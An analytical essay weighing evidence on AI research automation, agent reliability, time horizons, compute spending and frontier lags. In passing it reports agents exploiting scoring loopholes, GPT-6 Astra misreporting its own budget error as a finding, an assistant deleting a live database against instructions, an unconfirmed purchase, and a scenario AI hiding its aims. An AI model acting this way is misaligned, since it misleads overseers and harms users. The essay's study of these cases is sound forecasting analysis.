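In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions that have no score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to review what it produced. The agent had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each paper, plus computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped its most ambitious aims within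 ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design, it added caveats instead of changing the design. It finished with more than half of its AI budget unspent. The original authors scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who lead the slow-diffusion side, were on the team. But the team released the reviews publicly, and a second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Larger collections of agents' work support the same conclusion. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyses 252 solutions to AI research tasks and finds that agents mostly combined known techniques. When they tried something else, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a valid new approach. In the runs behind *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Code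 repeatedly treated a long-established way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

On the other side, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Mathematics has produced stronger evidence. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counts three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year.

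One was the Jacobian conjecture, about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included it in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. The other two came from a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro showed that the answer to one was no, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of the other by constructing a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that finite groups cannot approximate.

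These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI can do only routine research. But people had posed the problems years earlier, so the AI did not have to decide which questions were worth asking. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise people put into choosing problems and verifying solutions. It calls the three results weak evidence that mathematics as a whole is speeding up.

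### Whether easy checking explains the contrast

The obvious explanation is that a computer can check a proof, while only experts can judge an open-ended paper. An AI can make thousands of attempts at a proof and discard every one that fails, but it has no comparable check for whether its dataset is too small to support a conclusion.

Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's agents had a numerical score to improve and still did badly. METR found mixed results when it compared public records across fields. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, even though all seven have simple scores. In one of them, a public contest to train a small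 language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

The computing power each attempt needs may matter as much as how easy the result is to check. A failed line of proof wastes only the computing power used to think of it, while a failed training method wastes hours on expensive chips. The training method's score is also partly random, which is how Epoch AI's agents could inflate their scores. If computing power is the main factor, AI will speed up the parts of research that need only small experiments, and the available computing power will limit the rest.

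The difference may instead come from the models and budgets used. Kirgis and colleagues relied mainly on Opus 4.8 and a few thousand dollars, while Claude Fable and Astra produced two of the three mathematical results. METR also notes that people have spent heavily on finding software flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping discoveries about AI training secret. If this explanation is right, the newest models should do much better on the same research tests in 2027 with larger budgets. They should still struggle with questions that no easy test can answer if the first explanation is right.

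### Readings to look for in 2027

The thresholds below are rough, and the coding forecast starts from an uplift of 2 in August 2026.

| Reading | Speed-up keeps growing | Speed-up levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Pace due to AI at Anthropic, late 2027 | 3 or more | 2 or less |
| Coding uplift, August 2027 | 6 if d = 5 months, 12 if d = 3.5 | 3 or less |
| Epoch AI's test, on a method the model has not seen | Most of the human gain | Less than half |
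| Original authors' reviews of agents' papers | Regular acceptances | Mostly rejections |
| Anthropic's tasks at Level 5 | A clear and rising share | Close to zero |
| Public records for training speed | Clearly faster improvement | The old rate |

The two tests of research judgement are the most useful because outsiders can run them. If reviewers regularly reject papers by the best models available in December 2027, that would be strong evidence that SAR has not arrived, because a company would hardly prefer AI to a team of the world's best researchers if the AI couldn't write an acceptable conference paper. Regular acceptances would be weaker evidence for the fast forecast, because Narayanan already allows that AI may soon overcome its present limits in creativity and judgement, and he expects people to remain the bottleneck even then.

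A flat trend in public training-speed records would be weaker evidence than a sharp rise, because companies can keep their best methods secret. A rise would be especially convincing if the contestants had little computing power and AI had supplied most of the ideas.

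## Whether agents work reliably outside tests

An agent, an AI that carries out the steps of a task by itself, can do well on average and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Suppose a job has ten steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing the job. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 99%. The difference grows with the length of the job.

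| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

This arithmetic holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent that gets 95% of steps right notices nine in ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps, it gets about 99.5% of steps right and finishes 95% of ten-step jobs. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. But some mistakes are hard or impossible to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

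The arithmetic also assumes that mistakes are independent. If an agent fails a task because it can't do it, trying again won't help, and a second AI may not catch the error either. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, found that when models from two different labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

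For most of its tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to the results and reads off the lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

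success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures give a b of about 0.8, and extending the same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons.

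If the time horizons for different success rates grow at the same rate, agents that complete a task half the time will later complete it dependably. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about eight doublings behind. If horizons double every four months, agents would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in ten months, and 99% of the time in about two years and eight months. At the average rate since 2019, a doubling every seven months, reaching 99% would take almost five years. These figures are rough, and the assumption of equal growth may not hold. In early 2026 the 50% horizon began to grow faster than the 80% horizon, though a contributor to the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* thought this might be noise in the 50% estimates.

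### Running out of long tasks

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results had also become more sensitive to the analysis, and correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

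In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split up, but a team can divide a month-long project. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. To the extent that it does work, Jurkovic's requirement of a six-week horizon for a superhuman coder is more plausible than Lifland's ten years.

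METR's latest update (Kinniment et al., 20 November 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The top of Cotra's January range was 40 hours. At that doubling rate, 12 hours in February would grow to about 90 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's revised guess.

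METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

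Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made some earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above that range.

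### Tests closer to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it times on these tasks know as little about the project as a new hire would. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An AI with a horizon of a week in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

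In the November update, METR also tested models' judgement. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

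Even in coding, how reliable an agent appears depends heavily on what counts as success. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 three attempts at each of 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It passed 58 of the 63 runs. Three of the five failures were on the same task, so it passed at least 18 tasks every time. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, instead grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a maintainer can have good reasons to reject code that works.

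Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

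In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models, nor any of the four others tested, met the employee standard. However, Epoch AI removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It dropped a basic charting task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The average score could therefore stay flat while AI takes over more of the work, so the number of tasks removed is also a useful signpost.

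The Remote Labor Index offers a wider sample by testing agents on freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. This is rapid progress, though some of the gain may come from better software around the model, and the agent still fails about five projects in six.

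The gap between tests and real work also exists inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own tasks. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

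This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derives the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete as written, an objection Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length.

Rabanser and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, measured reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of how often they succeed, but on the general tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. In the airline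 tasks they broke the rules much less often than older models, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

This doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A model can therefore become far more useful while its consistency falls. The study is better evidence that people still can't predict which attempts will fail, at least with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest tested.

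### Errands on the web

Booking a flight to Paris, the task in the joint essay, tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary website. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces further gains in computer use. A success rate near 73% would still be far too low for someone who wants an agent to book a flight with their credit card without having to check the booking.

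Agents do much better when they don't have to navigate web pages. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, connected Fable 5 to 17 live business accounts, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Salesforce, and the model completed all 47 tasks. The test comes from Composio, which sells such connections. Even a perfect score on 47 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks would take about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure.

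### Where errors are cheap and where they are costly

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose booking a flight by hand takes time worth $10, and a wrong booking costs $500. Using an agent saves money only if it gets fewer than 2% of bookings wrong. Now suppose an AI company's agent attempts code that would take a researcher $300 worth of time to write. Each attempt costs $20 in computing power, and an automatic test discards the failures. Using the agent saves money at any success rate above 7%.

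The early steps of *AI 2027* resemble work that people can check, while broad automation of the economy often resembles work that demands high assurance. Both sides accepted something like this distinction in *Asterisk*. They expected AI to be reliable enough to be useful where people can reasonably check its work, but thought it might still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. So if agents still fail to book flights in 2028, that will be weak evidence about whether AI can automate research.

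But errors inside a lab aren't always minor or easy to catch. Epoch AI could not have used an automatic test to detect that GPT-6 Astra had misread its own experiment, and a similar misreading before a large training run could waste months. Such errors matter more as AI moves from writing code to deciding what to study.

A takeover would also require AIs to be reliable when mistakes have serious consequences. An AI that hides its aims can't simply discard a failed attempt and try again, because one careless lie may expose it. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, contradictory lies expose Agent-4. Agents as erratic as those of 2026 would struggle to sustain such a deception, though the scenario involves far more capable systems.

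### Results that would count against each side by 2028

Continued failure at research work that can't be checked automatically would count most against the fast forecast. Under that forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, and a SAR should be able to design a useful evaluation and notice when its own experiment is broken. If METR's staff still reject nearly all AI-designed evaluations at the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's researchers still have to redo the pilot experiments, SAR has almost certainly not arrived. An 80% horizon that stopped growing while the 50% horizon kept rising would also count against the forecast. Agents would then attempt longer tasks without becoming reliable at them, and the people who check the results would become the bottleneck.

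Tests on everyday errands could count more heavily against the slow-diffusion forecast than against the takeover forecast, because its supporters expect failures like the flight to Paris to continue for longer. If agents made 3,000 bookings on ordinary websites in 2028 and an independent tester found no serious errors, that would be strong evidence against slow diffusion. Failure would be weak evidence, since neither side expected agents to succeed by then.

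Rapid gains by agents on paid work would also count against the slow-diffusion forecast. On the Remote Labor Index, their odds of success have risen about sevenfold, and another rise of that size would take the automation rate from 15.8% to about 58%. The harder test is whether airlines, banks and similar businesses let agents issue refunds or change accounts without review, and whether the agents make fewer costly mistakes than staff do. If both happen, unreliability would no longer be a good reason to expect slow diffusion, and that forecast would have to depend on how long organisations take to change.

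## Whether computing power and investment keep growing through 2028

The fast forecast depends on computing power because companies need it to train their best models and researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better training methods. In *AI 2027*, training compute accounts for about half of AI progress, and even superhuman AI researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

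Forecasters disagree about how much a slowdown would matter. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so if compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double. But their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which the fast side expects. Lifland and Kokotajlo already assume that training compute and research staff will grow more slowly after 2026. In their February 2026 estimate, this assumption delayed the takeoff by a year or less, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

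### Spending so far and projections to 2028

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. Even so, Dean's forecast of $600 billion for AI datacentres worldwide in 2026 now looks low, since Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

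The AI companies' own spending is also close to the scenario's. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion, Epoch AI reports, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year.

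Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Dean had expected about 2.2-fold. The figures use different units and are only roughly comparable, but the premise of continued growth has clearly held so far.

If an AI company's computing power quadruples each year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, its share of the total must keep rising. This is possible for now because most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. According to clawdbytes (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole xAI datacentre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of another. But at these growth rates, a company that starts with 10% of the total would need 24% after two years and 56% after four. According to the same summary, sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending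 to more than double every year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027.

The four big companies have said only that they will spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach $1 trillion unless there is a serious effort to slow AI down. The table shows projected spending to 2028 under three assumptions, in trillions of dollars.

| Assumption | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
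| Growth of 70% a year, roughly the recent rate | 0.73 | 1.24 | 2.11 |
| $1 trillion in 2027, then the same percentage growth again | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Spending stalls | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Even in the last row, computing power keeps growing, because the companies add new chips to the ones they already have. Suppose that capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2026, that each year's chips provide 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar as the previous year's, and that the companies retire no old chips. With flat spending, capacity would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, nearly tripling in two years. If it kept growing at the 2026 rate, it would rise almost sevenfold over the same period.

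### Power, chips, memory, local opposition and money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of datacentre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an article in The Information. At that price, $1 trillion buys 20 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. The same article cites a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030.

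Slow grids are more likely to delay particular sites than to stop total computing power from growing faster than energy capacity. Datacentres can take a larger share of the electricity supply, and newer chips do more work per watt. A Stanford course page that draws on Epoch AI's estimates puts the growth of energy capacity at 15% a year and concludes that usable computing power can grow no faster, but computing power grew 2.6-fold in the past year.

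The course page's figure for chip production, 45% growth a year, is a bigger problem for the fast forecasts. Combined with Dean's 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips, it means that the computing power manufactured each year is roughly double the previous year's. That growth is rapid but well short of fourfold.

Memory could be an even tighter limit. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data, is growing 28% a year, according to Stanford's page. AI companies can get more memory for a while by outbidding phone and computer makers, but if they came to buy most of the supply, AI could grow only as fast as memory factories do.

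Local opposition can also hold up a datacentre. If developers can build elsewhere, the opposition mostly delays new capacity and makes it more expensive. Bans across whole states or countries would matter much more.

Money may run short before any of these. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Raising spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion would require another $270 billion from higher earnings, borrowing or new investors.

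The companies have also committed to large future spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, partly for energy and equipment. Meta will start paying rent on two large datacentre projects in 2028 and 2029. Such contracts make a sudden stop in spending in 2027 less likely, but they would also make one more damaging.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. The Information, in an article promoting a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, concludes that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because lenders may be willing to finance a leading AI company's expansion but hesitate to lend to the firms that rent chips to it.

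### Progress from better algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

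An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic spends the rest on experiments, synthetic training data, failed or unreleased models, and running Claude for customers and staff. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

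Anthropic's statement that most Claude models trained in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations leaves room for large exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that Anthropic's next big training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 15 times that amount. The statement also covers only Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their data. Google DeepMind, by contrast, cited more computing power as one reason its recent model was above trend.

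Independent estimates also find fast algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but it measures the fall in compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader.

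To see what these estimates imply for a stall, multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. The share of progress due to algorithms is then:

share = log(yearly gain in efficiency) / [log(yearly gain in efficiency) + log(yearly growth in training compute)]

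The table assumes that training compute grew fourfold a year and then stops growing, while algorithms keep improving as before. It starts from the old ECI trend of 14 points a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of progress due to algorithms | ECI points a year after the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 44% | 6 |
| 6-fold | 56% | 8 |
| 16-fold | 67% | 9 |
| 60-fold | 75% | 10 |

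For comparison, *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. On any of these figures, if training compute stopped growing, AI progress would slow but continue at close to half its old rate or better. If AI also doubled the speed of algorithmic research, progress in the six-fold row would be 16 points a year, faster than before compute stopped growing.

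The test "if spending stalls, takeoff fails" no longer works well, because computing power can keep growing when spending stalls, and a company can train a frontier model with a small part of the computing power it already has. McCandlish expects progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more algorithmic research.

The table favors the fast forecasts too much in one respect, because it treats algorithms and computing power as independent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grows with scale. Some of the gain that statisticians credit to algorithms would therefore not have appeared in small models. Researchers also need computing power to find new algorithms, and they may need more as AI gives them more ideas to test.

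Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to METR's finding on this. A company whose staff become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, against METR's guess of 80%. The purchases matter because, in the formula Kwa used, AI that doubles what researchers can do raises progress only 1.46-fold by itself, but progress doubles if the company also doubles their computing power. METR was confident that *training* compute had not caused the speed-up, but that does not rule out compute used for experiments.

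If Tadepalli is right, a stall in spending would weaken the fast forecast more than Kaplan's figures suggest. Outsiders may be able to check this, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Regular snapshots would show whether research compute is growing along with uplift.

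### Four combinations of spending and pace

Spending is more informative alongside the pace of progress. Here, spending "stalls" if the four big companies spend no more in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and progress "holds" if the best ECI score keeps rising by at least 14 points a year.

| Outcome | Fast-takeover side | Slow-diffusion side |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows, pace holds | Expected, but money could explain it | Compatible, since the thesis allows fast progress |
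| Spending grows, pace falls | Serious evidence against a self-sustaining speed-up | Supports its doubts about methods |
| Spending stalls, pace holds | Strong evidence that software can carry progress | Loses computing power as a brake, keeps adoption |
| Spending stalls, pace falls | Later dates, with little learned about automated research | Gains support if the cause is customers who won't pay |

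The second outcome would damage the fast side most. Companies would have more chips and better AI researchers than ever and still make slower progress, so research problems would be getting harder faster than AI could help with them. In the third outcome, progress would continue without the extra money that both sides agree has helped so far. That would raise the probability of a takeoff even if investors were losing faith in AI. Slow-diffusion forecasters could still point out that the stall in investment suggests businesses are not finding enough uses for the technology.

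A datacentre that a company pays for in 2027 may not train a model until 2028, so a fall in spending takes a year or more to affect the ECI. It would be better to compare the ECI's pace with the computing power in use than with spending, and Epoch AI can estimate that computing power from chip sales. By the end of 2028 there will probably be only one or two useful comparisons.

Anthropic has already said it will delay its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks. If several companies chose longer delays, growth could slow, but that slowdown would not be evidence for either forecast.

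### What a financial crash would change

A crash could have causes unrelated to how well AI works, such as a rise in interest rates or the failure of a large lender. Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely, but it lists a sudden loss of chip or electricity supply among the shocks that could cause one.

If a crash halved spending at the start of 2027 and spending stayed at that level for two years, computing capacity would still roughly double by the end of 2028, on the same assumptions as before. It would then be about 15 months behind a path of 2.6-fold growth a year. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would probably fail, and companies that depend on investors might sell their chips or close, but whoever bought the chips cheaply could continue the research.

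The fast side's account of automated research is about what AI does with the computing power available, so a crash wouldn't refute it. But forecasters who gave dates without allowing for a crash should count the missed dates as errors. The AI Futures Project's condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible clearly excludes government intervention to slow AI. Whether the condition also excludes a crash is less clear, because nobody would choose a crash.

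The cause of the crash matters more for the slow-diffusion forecast. The crash would be good evidence for slow diffusion if investors left because businesses had tried AI and found it not worth the price, but almost no evidence if they left because of a banking crisis while customers kept buying.

A crash might provide an unusually clear test of automated research. If a company's models kept improving as fast as before the crash, with nearly fixed computing power and fewer staff, AI's own contribution would be one of the few remaining explanations.

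## How far the leading lab is ahead and whether defenders keep up

If one company gets a year ahead of all the others, its AI could act before anybody has a comparable system to stop it. Buterin's hope that defenders will have strong AI of their own therefore depends on a short frontier lag. This lag is the time that a rival, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) or the public needs to reach the capability the leader already has. But a short lag also means that criminals soon get the leader's more dangerous abilities, in a form that no company can withdraw.

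### Turning points into months

A gap in ECI points converts into a lag as follows:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

At the AI Futures Project's growth rate of 15 points a year, a nine-point gap is a lag of about seven months. If everyone's pace doubled, that gap would be a lag of less than four months. If the pace doubled but the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would grow to 17.5 points.

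| Points gained per year | Lag, if the gap is 9 points | Gap, if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.2 months | 8.75 points |
| 30 | 3.6 months | 17.5 points |
| 60 | 1.8 months | 35 points |

The length of a lead in months matters most for defences that people have to build and install, such as air filters. When one AI is trying to break into a network that another AI guards, the gap in ability probably matters more. That gap would widen during a takeoff as progress sped up, so a rival that stayed exactly seven months behind would be in an ever weaker position.

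It would be worse if only the leader sped up. Suppose the leader moves to 30 points a year while a rival nine points behind stays at 15. A year later the gap is 24 points. The rival has the score the leader had 9.6 months earlier, but at its own pace it needs another 19 months to reach the leader's current score. Most published lags measure how long ago the leader had the rival's current score, so they would understate a lead like this.

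### The leading companies and their followers

The top American companies are very close in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November 2026 with about the same ECI score, so Anthropic and OpenAI were a few weeks apart at most. OpenAI held the previous record. Google was also close in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same score that month, 53. *AI 2027* puts the rivals of its leading lab, OpenBrain, three to nine months behind. That lead now looks too large, at least for released models.

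Moonshot, which makes the Chinese model in Willison's title, offered it through its own servers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The model scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another of the firm's indexes, one designed for comparisons over time. It defines an open-weight model's lag at launch as the number of days since a public proprietary model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at launch and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day and drops suddenly with each strong release, so a single reading is a poor guide to the trend. Across the major releases the paper lists since 2024, the lag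 at launch has mostly been between two and six months, with no obvious decline.

Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or eight ECI points, up from three months, or seven points, in its October 2025 estimate. The AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months on the ECI in judging that *AI 2027* was basically right to put DeepCent six months behind. Some of this disagreement may come from the growth rate, since an eight-point gap is four months at 24 points a year but 6.4 months at 15 points a year. The scores are also uncertain. In spring 2026, Epoch AI scored the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152 (interval 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 (interval 156 to 167).

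The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail by 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so followers are probably further behind on unfamiliar work than public benchmarks suggest.

### What the leaders have not released

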